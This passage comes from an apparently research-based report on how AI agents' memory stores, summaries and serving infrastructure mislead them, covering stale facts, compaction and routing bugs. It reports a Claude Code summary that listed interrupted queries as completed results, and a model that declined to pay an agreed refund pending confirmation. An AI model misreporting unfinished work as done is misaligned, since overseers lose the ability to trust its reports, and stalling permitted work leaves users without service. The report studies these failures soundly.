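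The old fact ranked first for 88% of the questions that asked about the change, but for only 25.5% of the everyday requests in the third probe. The toy example with the commuting plan therefore exaggerates how often an old note ranks first. Even when the new fact was among the 20 entries, the model failed 56% of the recognition questions and 79% of the everyday requests. Combined with the overall scores, these rates imply that about two-thirds of LightMem's failures on the two probes occurred with the new fact in the context.

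### When the old and new facts are both in view

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an obsolete fact by changing a single statement. For each of 74 questions, they gave a model four numbered statements and told it that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. One version contained the current fact and three unrelated statements, and the other swapped one of the unrelated statements for the obsolete fact.

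When the context included the obsolete fact, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the answer was the obsolete value. The context had the same number of statements with or without the obsolete fact, so its length can't explain the drop.

Retrieving more text didn't help either. When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the current fact was in the context every time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 88.5% on questions with no obsolete version of the fact, and from 25.7% to 12.2% on questions that had one.

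Many of the "current" facts in these tests are false in the real world, a confound that Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, an early statement correctly gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training as well as on the obsolete statement.

Murshed's real facts reduce this problem. Without any retrieved text, Qwen2.5-14B answered only 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 24.4%. Murshed then compared two stores. For each of the 468 questions, both stores' searches put the same statement first. One store had overwritten the old versions of each fact, and the other had kept them, so they appeared lower in the results.

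| Store | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Old versions kept | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Without years, the text doesn't show which version is current, so the model has to guess from the order. Qwen apparently treated the last statement as the latest. It did worse when the search put the newest version first than with an ordinary similarity search, and it did better when Murshed reversed the order. When the text includes reliable dates, old versions do almost no harm in this test.

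Some products record which facts are out of date but don't use that information when they search. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks. In a test on 150 facts, Qwen2.5-14B answered 59.3% of questions correctly from Graphiti's default results and 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports an even larger gap for memory systems in general. They passed 6.0% of tests when the retrieved text contained harmful outdated content and 75.8% when it didn't. This comparison isn't controlled, since the questions that bring up outdated content may be harder for other reasons.

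### Does memory help an agent finish a job?

Answering a question is easier to test than doing a job, but a wrong action usually does more harm than a wrong answer. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents on jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, each spread over several sessions. For example, a customer might agree to a partial refund in one session but ask the agent not to pay it yet, then change the amount in a later session. In another session, the agent has to make the payment. A program then checks the records to see whether the agent did the right thing.

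Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini never completed a job that depended on an earlier session. Every kind of memory helped, raising its success rate on the simplest of these jobs to between 55% and 100%. Even without memory, it completed 83% to 100% of the jobs that didn't depend on earlier sessions, which left little room for improvement.

When facts had changed between sessions, the kind of memory made a large difference to how many jobs were completed. The table gives the percentage of these jobs completed in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

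| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search over past sessions | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
| Fact store that replaces old values | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |

Similarity search was also unpredictable. With it, GPT-4.1-mini completed 45%, 90% and 75% of the customer support jobs in three runs that differed only in the random generation of the tasks, so a developer who ran the test once could have been misled.

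Summaries did well here, although they lost many standing instructions in the compaction experiments. These histories were much shorter, at about five sessions, and the summary had to keep an amount or setting that was central to the job. The summariser could also drop the old value each time it rewrote the summary.

In a pilot run with GPT-4.1-mini, similarity search retrieved the current value in 55 episodes where the fact had changed, and the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them. The true number of failures is probably somewhat lower. A person checked 100 episodes from the study and disagreed with the automatic count in seven, each time because the agent had used the value in a form that the program missed. "Ignored" is also too harsh a word for some of these cases, because the transcripts show agents asking the user which value was right, as well as picking the old value or averaging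 the two.

Mishra and Mishra also added outdated records to the memory for the customer support jobs. When they did so at a rate of 30%, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points with a hybrid store, which combined similarity search with a fact store, and by 20 points with the fact store alone. Only the hybrid store's drop remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (adjusted *p* = 0.030).

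Memory cost so little that a single wrong refund would matter far more than its price. On the simplest customer support jobs, a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store, $0.00073 with similarity search, $0.00095 with summaries and $0.00126 with full transcripts. The fact store gave the most improvement per dollar in customer support and personal assistance. Similarity search gave the most in IT operations, where the fact store missed many details.

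### When a store does worse than no memory

Mishra and Mishra's agents couldn't do the dependent jobs without memory, so even an unreliable memory helped. Other agents could do their jobs without notes, and outdated notes can leave them worse off than having none.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the main study of this effect, simulated an agent that learns from experience which tool works for a task. After a stable period, the environment stopped accepting that tool and required a different one. The agent then completed 21.0% of its tasks with a memory store that only adds entries, compared with 30.9% with no memory. A version with real files and software gave almost the same figures, 20.3% and 29.8%.

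The loss was much larger in a test with user preferences. After the preferences had reversed, an agent with the add-only store succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The current session already contained evidence of the new preference, so the agent without memory had little to mislead it.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when this happens. Let *p* be the probability that a search returns an outdated fact, *f* the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the notes that are still correct. Memory is worse than nothing when

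*p* × *f* > *b*.

If the search returns an outdated fact in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, outdated facts lower its success rate by 30 percentage points. Memory is worth having only if correct notes raise the rate by more than that, and they may help less than one would expect. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that on web tasks where agents had no strong preference, they adopted conflicting notes 25 to 41 points more often than helpful ones, partly because the helpful notes often repeated what was already there.

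The agent in these three tests was a fixed program, not a language model, so the results show what happens if an agent relies on its notes in a certain way, but not how often real models do so. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in only one benchmark. There the add-only store scored 58.3% and a store that replaced old facts scored 89.0%, but they didn't report a score without memory. On a version with a much longer history, the order reversed, with the add-only store scoring 35% and the researchers' own method, which withdraws contradicted facts, scoring zero.

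Overwriting old notes doesn't always solve the problem either. In the tool simulation, a store that kept only the latest successful experience also scored 21.0%. The agent kept using the old tool, which no longer worked, so it had no new success to replace the old note.

Overwriting can also destroy information that an agent needs later. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier states correctly. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents repeatedly rewrote their notes. Feedback from the website, such as a message that an action was invalid, remained in the notes after two steps in only 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, versus 1.29 for agents that only added to their notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also found that banning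 in-place rewrites improved results, because each rewrite built on the mistakes of the last one.

These findings are compatible with the harm that add-only stores cause. An agent may need an old address to answer a question about last year, but it also needs to know that the address is out of date. Most of the damage in Murshed's experiment came from showing the model old and new facts with nothing to tell them apart.

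### Do larger models rely less on old notes?

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether larger models are less likely to be misled by out-of-date facts. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In a typical scenario, the context has a calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B and an old note that puts it in Room A. The calendar is always right, and without the note every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time.

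The researchers then made the note look more credible in three steps, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

| Model | Plain old note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

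The 8B model always ignored a plain, outdated note but always followed the most credible-looking version, which reduced its accuracy from 100% to zero. Here a real language model did worse with a memory than without one, though the memory was a single note and not a whole store.

Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note separately to find out what made models rely on it. A newer date increased reliance by 52 and 56 points in the two larger models, but by only 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. A date one day newer was enough, and making the note newer than that added little. The larger models also read the dates more accurately, so they may have followed the note because they interpreted its date correctly. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at every size. Removing the label that marked the text as notes added 23 to 39 points.

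Believing the newer of two messages is often sensible, since a later note about a meeting may well report a change of room. The models went wrong because the researchers had put a false date on the note. In practice, an old note could get a false date if a harness saved it again and stamped it with the new date. Murshed's result with years also depends on the years being right.

In another set of scenarios the context had no calendar, and the models followed the outdated note 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran's description of this as over-trust at every model size seems too strong, because the models had no sign that the note was out of date and a careful person would probably have followed it too. A more informative condition stored both the old and the new value in memory. The two smaller models chose the old value half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did.

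Three Llama models gave partly similar results. A newer date had little effect on the 1B model but increased reliance by 53 points in the 3B model and 41 points in the 8B model. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering didn't help, but the researchers tried this only in the scenarios without a calendar, where the models had no other evidence to reason from.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the harness presented the conflict. Adding a source and a date to each item raised the 8B model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the 0.6B model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the outdated item brought all four models to at least 95%.

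### Artificial tests and stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from invented conversations. Language models wrote the scenarios in STALE, and the unrelated conversations around them came from another benchmark rather than the same imaginary user. The researchers also rejected any pair in which the change was too obvious. Real users often say that they have moved or changed jobs, so the 55.2% score on these hard cases doesn't show how often an assistant gets a user's circumstances right.

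Some of the scenarios are debatable too. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot, and the model is meant to conclude that the user has moved. The user could equally be on holiday in the desert, so a cautious model might keep the old address until it knew more.

Murshed's study answers part of this objection. It uses real facts and the real dates they changed, so it shows that the search problem doesn't depend on made-up facts. But it fits those facts into sentence templates and includes only facts that changed. None of these studies measured how often outdated facts lead to mistakes in ordinary use, which would require the histories of real users.

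A second objection is that better models will solve the problem, and the results in STALE partly support it. Within each model family, the larger model did better. Qwen3.5 scored 14.6% at 9B and 31.3% at 27B, while Gemini 3.1 scored 22.4% as Flash-Lite and 55.2% as Pro. But GPT-5.4 scored half as much as the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, so general ability doesn't reliably predict performance on this test. The study included no Claude models, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

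Mishra and Mishra tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on customer support tasks in which facts had changed. It completed 75% with similarity search and 100% with a summary or a fact store. This gap is narrower than the average gap for GPT-4.1-mini, but it comes from one small test. A better model may get more of these cases right when the context shows which fact is newer, but it can't when the harness has left out the dates. The Qwen3 results suggest that it may be more easily misled by wrong dates.

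Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the same jobs, even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, while the three models in the main study completed every job. It quoted the changed refund correctly but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier message repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a company might prefer it to an agent that pays any amount recorded in its notes.

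## How do errors enter the records that later sessions rely on?

Claude Opus 4.8 declined to pay a changed refund amount because its only evidence for the change was one of its own earlier messages. After a compaction, most agents have no better evidence of their earlier actions, because a summary has replaced the tool results that could expose mistakes in the summary.

Ruth's assistant, for example, has no reason to check the outbox once its notes list the unsent reply to her landlord as sent. The next summariser reads that note along with the new part of the history, so the error can pass into later summaries.

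### An interrupted command recorded as a result

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents an error like this in Claude Code. On July 11, 2026, the author had the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, execute a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The results of the first two queries, A1 and A2, appeared in the terminal, but the system's time limit stopped the script before it had saved them to a file. The script ended with exit code 143, which means that another process had ordered it to stop.

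Claude Code then compacted the history. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific values from their results, and left out the exit code. A new session on Opus 4.6 started from this summary and treated both results as confirmed. The author also mentioned the results in a separate conversation in Anthropic's chat product, and the model there accepted them too. Only the output file showed the error. It contained 11 attempted queries, all of which had failed.

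The paper attributes the error to confusing output shown on the screen with output saved by a program. Databases avoid this confusion by counting a transaction as complete only when a record of it is in permanent storage. The later session could have opened the output file with a single tool call, but it had no sign that this claim needed checking more than any other.

The title's claim that such tools "fabricate" results doesn't quite fit this case, because A1 and A2 did return data, which the summary wrongly presented as finished work. The paper also doesn't explain how the file came to hold 11 failed queries if the script stopped before saving anything. The file may have come from a different run.

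One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. It comes from a single heavy user, at the end of an hours-long session. The author calls three other failures from the same two days structurally identical, including a database that had silently stopped updating for 20 days, but doesn't trace any of them to a summary. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about Claude Code's compaction to show whether it routinely ignores exit codes or just missed this one. The conditions are common, though, since agents often run commands with time limits, and any script that prints results before saving them can leave the same misleading output.

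### How often do summaries contain unsupported claims?

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and summarise its own history with OpenClaw's prompt. Another model then checked the 26,881 entries in the resulting 667 summaries and found no support for 17.9% of them in the tool results or the previous summary.

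| Part of the summary | Entries | No support found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An unsupported entry isn't necessarily false. It may be a plan for the next step, which is the model's own idea and so wouldn't appear in any tool result. It may also come from the user's original instructions, which the check didn't count as a source because they stay in the context anyway. The checking model tended to miss existing support, so the true shares of unsupported entries are probably lower. But the summaries do mix observations with the summariser's own plans and interpretations, and most compaction prompts encourage this. Of 29 prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agents, 21 call for decisions or next steps.

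Agents failed 44 of the 270 runs, nine of them because of a faulty task. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in a summary. Earlier tool results supported only four of those entries and contradicted three. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including some the friend hadn't asked for.

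These figures don't show that summaries caused 29 failures, because the agent may have misread the request by itself and then repeated the mistake in the summary. On a separate set of 168 tasks, the same model failed 15.9% of the time with the full history and 23.2% with summaries, so many of the failures would probably have happened without compaction.

Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary. But the summariser kept adding new ones, so each summary contained about four, however many summaries had come before it. In the Claude Code case, one false entry was carried forward, but these results suggest that agents more often have to deal with new ones.

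### Claims that lose their limits

A note can repeat a claim accurately and still mislead by leaving out who made it. Suppose a client writes to Ruth that the two of them have agreed on a 10% discount, and Ruth never replies. If the assistant records this as "10% discount agreed", it may apply the discount to the next invoice. The client may be right, but Ruth hasn't confirmed it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. In their example, a user says that she lives in Seattle, or an outside report says so, and in both cases the memory store ends up with "The user lives in Seattle". Her own statement is enough to justify changing her profile, but the report isn't. They define the error in terms of permitted uses. If Π(*ℓ*) is the set of uses that the source of a claim permits, and Π̂(*m*) is the set that the stored note *m* appears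 to permit, the note has gained false authority when

Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(*ℓ*),

meaning that the note appears to permit at least one use that the source does not.

To measure this, Zhan and colleagues made 350 pairs of histories from customer service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, while in the other, the same claim comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant, and the user never confirms it. They tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

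In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unconfirmed claim out of 350 lost its limits. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, kept 17.8% without their limits and kept 8.2% with them, so about two-thirds of the unconfirmed claims that reached the notes had lost their limits.

A model can also get a low error rate by storing very little. GPT-5.5 removed the limits from 5.2% of unconfirmed claims, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it also kept fewer of the claims that users had made themselves, 54.6% compared with 77.3%. In the one combination with no errors, the notes contained none of the unconfirmed claims.

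Zhan and colleagues then gave models a note without its source, along with a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of unauthorised cases and 49.4% of authorised ones. The rates are almost equal because the text was the same in both cases, so the models couldn't tell them apart. They also failed to act in about half of the authorised cases, so their failure to act in the unauthorised ones doesn't show that they were being careful.

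When the note did include its source, the rate of unauthorised actions fell only to 40.5%, so models still often ignored the limit when it was in their context. Some of these actions might be acceptable in practice. Under the test's rules, no tool result can authorise an action, but a company might decide to trust its own booking system.

Instructions can lose their limits in the same way. In an example from *Slipstream*, a coding agent had removed a function from one file and had to leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the code.

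### Handoffs between agents

When one agent hands work to another, the second depends on the first one's account, much as a later session depends on a summary. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 types. In one type, loss of conversation history, an agent unexpectedly loses part of its context and goes back to an earlier state of the work. For example, it might continue editing an old draft that another agent has already revised.

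*Token Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way to keep agents' copies of shared work consistent, reports a frequency of 2.8% for this type of failure in a collection of 1,642 annotated runs. The two largest groups were system design faults (44.2%) and agents working at cross purposes (32.3%). These percentages appear to be shares of all failures, so the 2.8% doesn't measure how often a handoff loses history.

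A measure that counts only lost history doesn't capture the total harm from bad handoffs, because an agent can receive a false result or an unconfirmed claim without losing any history. In the Claude Code case, for example, the error passed from one model version to another, though the second session had lost no history.

According to *Token Coherence*, the usual way to share work is to send the complete updated document to every agent that might need it. This gives each agent the current version, but the repeated copies use up tokens and fill the context faster, which presumably brings the next compaction sooner.

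### Context collapse

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that each rewrite of an agent's notes starts from text that earlier rewrites have already altered. The notes may therefore lose detail gradually, but a single rewrite can also remove nearly everything.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on what it learned from AppWorld tasks. A model rewrote all the notes at every step.

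| Notes | Length | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After the next rewrite | 122 tokens | 57.1% |
| No notes at all | 0 tokens | 63.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a model rewrote all its notes and removed more than 99% of the text, and accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points. They call this context collapse and consider it a general risk of having a model rewrite its notes in full, but they give no other example and don't report how often it happens.

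It is less certain that the shortened notes were worse than no notes. If the scores come from AppWorld's standard test set of 168 tasks, the agent solved 96 tasks with the short notes and 107 with none. A difference of 11 tasks could be due to chance.

### How losses compound

Suppose each rewrite keeps a fact with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier rewrites. The probability that the fact survives *n* rewrites is then *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.95 and ten rewrites,

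0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each rewrite keeps a fraction *p* of the remaining facts, about 60% of the original facts survive ten rewrites at *p* = 0.95. About 90% survive at *p* = 0.99, and about 35% at *p* = 0.90. The 300-call coding job in the earlier example went through nine compactions, which would leave about 63% of the facts at *p* = 0.95.

The formula assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving, that this chance stays the same from one rewrite to the next, and that a lost fact never comes back. The available measurements don't fit these assumptions well.

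In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026), Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then compacted the conversation three times, with more work in between. Averaged over five runs, the model retained 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have remained after three. The rounds also differed in severity, with total compression rising from 9 to 31 times, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from repetition alone.

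Zahn and Chana also report a 60% loss of facts, but that figure comes from a single compaction. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. The model then answered eight of 20 questions about these facts correctly and replied that it lacked the information for the other 12.

The 60% figure seems implausibly low. If the summary had kept 40% of the facts, it would have held 800 of them in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. In another test in the same paper, the same model answered no questions correctly after compressing the facts by a factor of five, ten or 20, all smaller than the factor of 37 here.

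When a question concerned a missing fact, the model said that it didn't know. But unless somebody asks about a lost decision, there is no such sign that it is missing. For example, a model that has lost the limit of seven retries can use the usual three and continue working.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found the opposite pattern, with most of the drop in accuracy coming in the first round. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 1,146 questions about ten software conversations. Each round shortened the context to about a sixth of its length and added roughly 60,000 tokens of new work. The model answered 90.1% correctly with the original conversation, 43.2% after the first round and 36.8% after the third.

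The model also answered 11.8% correctly with no conversation at all, so some answers were easy to guess. With this baseline subtracted, the first round kept about 40% of the model's gain from the conversation, and the next two rounds kept about 89% each. If every round had kept 40%, the score after three would have been about 17%. The first summary probably removed most of the facts that summarisers tend to drop, leaving facts that were easier to keep.

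How much survived also depended on the kind of fact. With the same correction for guessing, about 51% of what the model had learned about the user's preferences remained after three rounds, compared with 32% of the lessons from fixing bugs and 29% of the facts about the project.

An average survival rate can be misleading when some facts survive more reliably than others. If half the facts always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.9, the average for the first rewrite is 0.95. The formula with *p* = 0.95 predicts that 8% of the facts will remain after 50 rewrites, but just over 50% actually remain, nearly all of them from the half that always survives. Unsupported entries in Min and Chen's summaries also varied in how long they lasted. Of these entries, 20.5% reappeared in the next summary. At a constant rate, 0.9% would remain after three summaries, but 5.3%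 did.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that errors grow more than proportionally with the number of compactions when the agent can't recover the original text. The simple formula implies slower growth, with a loss of 40% after ten rewrites where proportional growth would give 50%. Zahn and Chana's results over three rounds fit the prediction, but those of Dennis and colleagues don't.

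Facts can also disappear or return together. In a test from *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten facts from a file. The researchers then deleted the file, and the agent went through many compactions. In one version, the harness put all ten facts back into the context after each compaction. In that version, 53 summaries contained all ten facts and 85 contained none. If each fact had an independent 50% chance of being in a summary, about one summary in 1,024 would contain all ten.

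Without this help, 106 summaries contained none of the facts, and two contained all ten after the facts had reappeared by accident. The agent also included all ten in its final report, because it had pieced together its own record from files that the harness had left on disk. This also departs from the formula, which assumes that a lost fact can't be recovered.

When facts are kept or lost together, the average survival rate is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular session. If each of ten facts has a 60% chance of surviving and they survive independently, the chance of keeping all ten is about 0.6% and the chance of losing all ten is about 0.01%. If they always survive or disappear together, those chances are 60% and 40%.

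## What goes wrong when a provider serves millions of sessions?

Rewriting a session's history can lose information even when the software works as designed. Large services also develop faults, which can look much the same to the user. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the spring of 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept removing the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's tests didn't catch either fault in time.

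Real use is much more varied than a test, which typically runs one version of a product on one kind of server, with no breaks between messages. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, from one week in June 2026. The sessions involved at least 27 models and 45 tools. The median session had 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes, but one in ten had more than 100 calls, and one in ten lasted about three hours or more.

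The longer a user pauses between messages, the less of the prompt is still in the cache. When a Copilot user replied within two minutes, typically at least 95% of the next request's text was cached. That fell to about 70% after two to ten minutes and close to zero after longer pauses. About 6.4% of sessions also switched models partway through, often after an error or a rate limit, and on average only 8% of the text in the first request after a switch was cached. Pauses and model switches shouldn't remove anything from the context, but the software has to handle each case correctly, and only tests that include them can check whether it does.

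Servers and releases vary too. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report for OpenAI's Codex team, states that engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn features on or off without a new release, and were removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Most never occur, but two people using the same product on the same day may get different behaviour.

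### Reasoning cleared on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that the reasons for an edit are available on later turns. When someone returned to a session after an hour without activity, the cache had expired and the next message required processing the whole history again. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News that this led to very high token costs for users. His team tried clearing old tool results, messages or reasoning from such sessions, and clearing the reasoning worked best.

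Anthropic released that change on March 26, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, on the first request after the break, but instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session.

The example session has four turns before a 70-minute break. R1 is the reasoning from the first turn, R2 is the reasoning from the second, and so on. The table shows which earlier reasoning the model receives at the start of each later turn.

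| Turn | Intended | With the bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, just after the break | R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R4, R5, R6 | R6 |
| 8 | R4, R5, R6, R7 | R7 |

The middle column assumes that cleared reasoning was meant to stay cleared. Anthropic writes that Claude Code would have gone back to "sending full reasoning history", but restoring R1 through R3 would have changed the text again and caused another cache miss.

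Suppose a payment service depends on a shared function, so in turn 5 the model writes a workaround instead of editing the function. In turn 7 the workaround is still in the history, but the reasoning behind it is gone. Unless the model gave its reason in a visible message, it may edit the shared function to tidy up the code. Users reported this sort of forgetfulness, along with repetition and odd tool choices.

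The damage was greater when a user sent a message while Claude Code was using a tool. The message started a new turn, so the model lost the reasoning for its current work.

The bug also caused cache misses, although the change that introduced it was meant to save money. On each turn the program removed reasoning that had been in the previous request, so part of the new request no longer matched the cached text. At the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 in Zhu, Jacob and colleagues' *TraceLab*, reading 200,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.10, and writing them again costs $1.25. The extra cost would be smaller when the start of the history still matched. Anthropic believes these misses explain why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

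It is hard to say how much the missing reasoning hurt the work, because Anthropic published no scores with and without the bug. Opus 4.6 did no worse on PaperBench when Salle and colleagues removed its older reasoning before each summary, but they removed it much less often than every turn.

### Why the reviews and tests passed

The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. One possible reason is that turn 5 is identical in both columns of the table, so a test that waited over an hour and then checked a single message would have passed. To expose the bug, a test needed a real or simulated pause of more than an hour and at least two turns after it.

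Anthropic also blames two unrelated experiments. One involved message queuing and ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but long breaks are fairly common. In Copilot, 5% of the pauses between turns lasted about 75 minutes or more. If pauses were independent, a session with three turns, the median, would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one that long:

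1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10.

A session with 15 turns has 14 pauses, and the chance that at least one lasts an hour or more is about 51%. These figures don't show how many people the bug affected, because they come from another product in another month and the display change protected many Claude Code sessions. Anthropic hasn't published that number. The figures do suggest that testers should treat an hour's break as ordinary use, especially in long sessions.

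Two other product changes made the complaints harder to interpret. Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning from March 4 to April 7, and an instruction in its system prompt to write less hurt coding quality from April 16 to 20. A complaint from April 5 could be due to the lower reasoning level, the bug or both. Anthropic had also started investigating complaints in early March, before the bug existed. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post about Anthropic's explanation, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the harness was at fault, not the models.

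### Short requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up separate servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 it was preparing, with a context window of a million tokens. From August 5, 2025, some ordinary short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, even though the conversations themselves had not been changed.

According to Anthropic, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. The rates were much lower on other platforms. They peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on September 4 and finished about two weeks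 later.

This was a serving fault, meaning the model received the right text but the machinery running it worked badly. Saving more history or writing better summaries wouldn't have helped. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers set up for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The other, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could remove the most likely next token from consideration. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and removing the workaround exposed it. It came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. The three faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, so the complaints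 didn't suggest a single cause.

### How a small error rate reaches many users

A rate of 0.8% sounds negligible, but a coding agent makes many requests. If each request has an independent probability *p* of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of *n* requests does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 50 requests at 0.8%, this is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Based on Copilot's call counts, a median session of 15 calls has an 11% chance of at least one misrouting, and a session of 100 calls has a 55% chance. At the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16%, a session of ten calls has a chance of about 83%.

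Anthropic's requests were not independent, however, because its routing is "sticky". Once a server has handled a request, later requests in the same conversation are likely to go to the same server. With 1,000 users who each send 50 requests, we can compare independent routing with the extreme case in which all of a user's requests go to the same server.

| | Each request routed independently | All requests follow the first |
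| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted requests | 400 | 400 |
| Users affected | about 331 | about 8 |
| Misrouted requests per affected user | about 1.2 | 50 |

The total is the same, but stickiness concentrates it on a few people, whose sessions go badly from start to finish while everyone else's are normal. The real service was somewhere between these extremes.

The 30% figure is consistent with stickiness concentrating the fault on fewer users. The median Copilot user had 11 turns in a week and the median turn had 4.5 calls, or very roughly 50 calls a week. If each call had been routed independently with a 0.8% chance of hitting the fault, three weeks of such use would have affected about 70% of users, even before the rate rose at the end of August. Claude Code users in 2025 may have worked differently, so this is only weak evidence of how much stickiness concentrated the fault.

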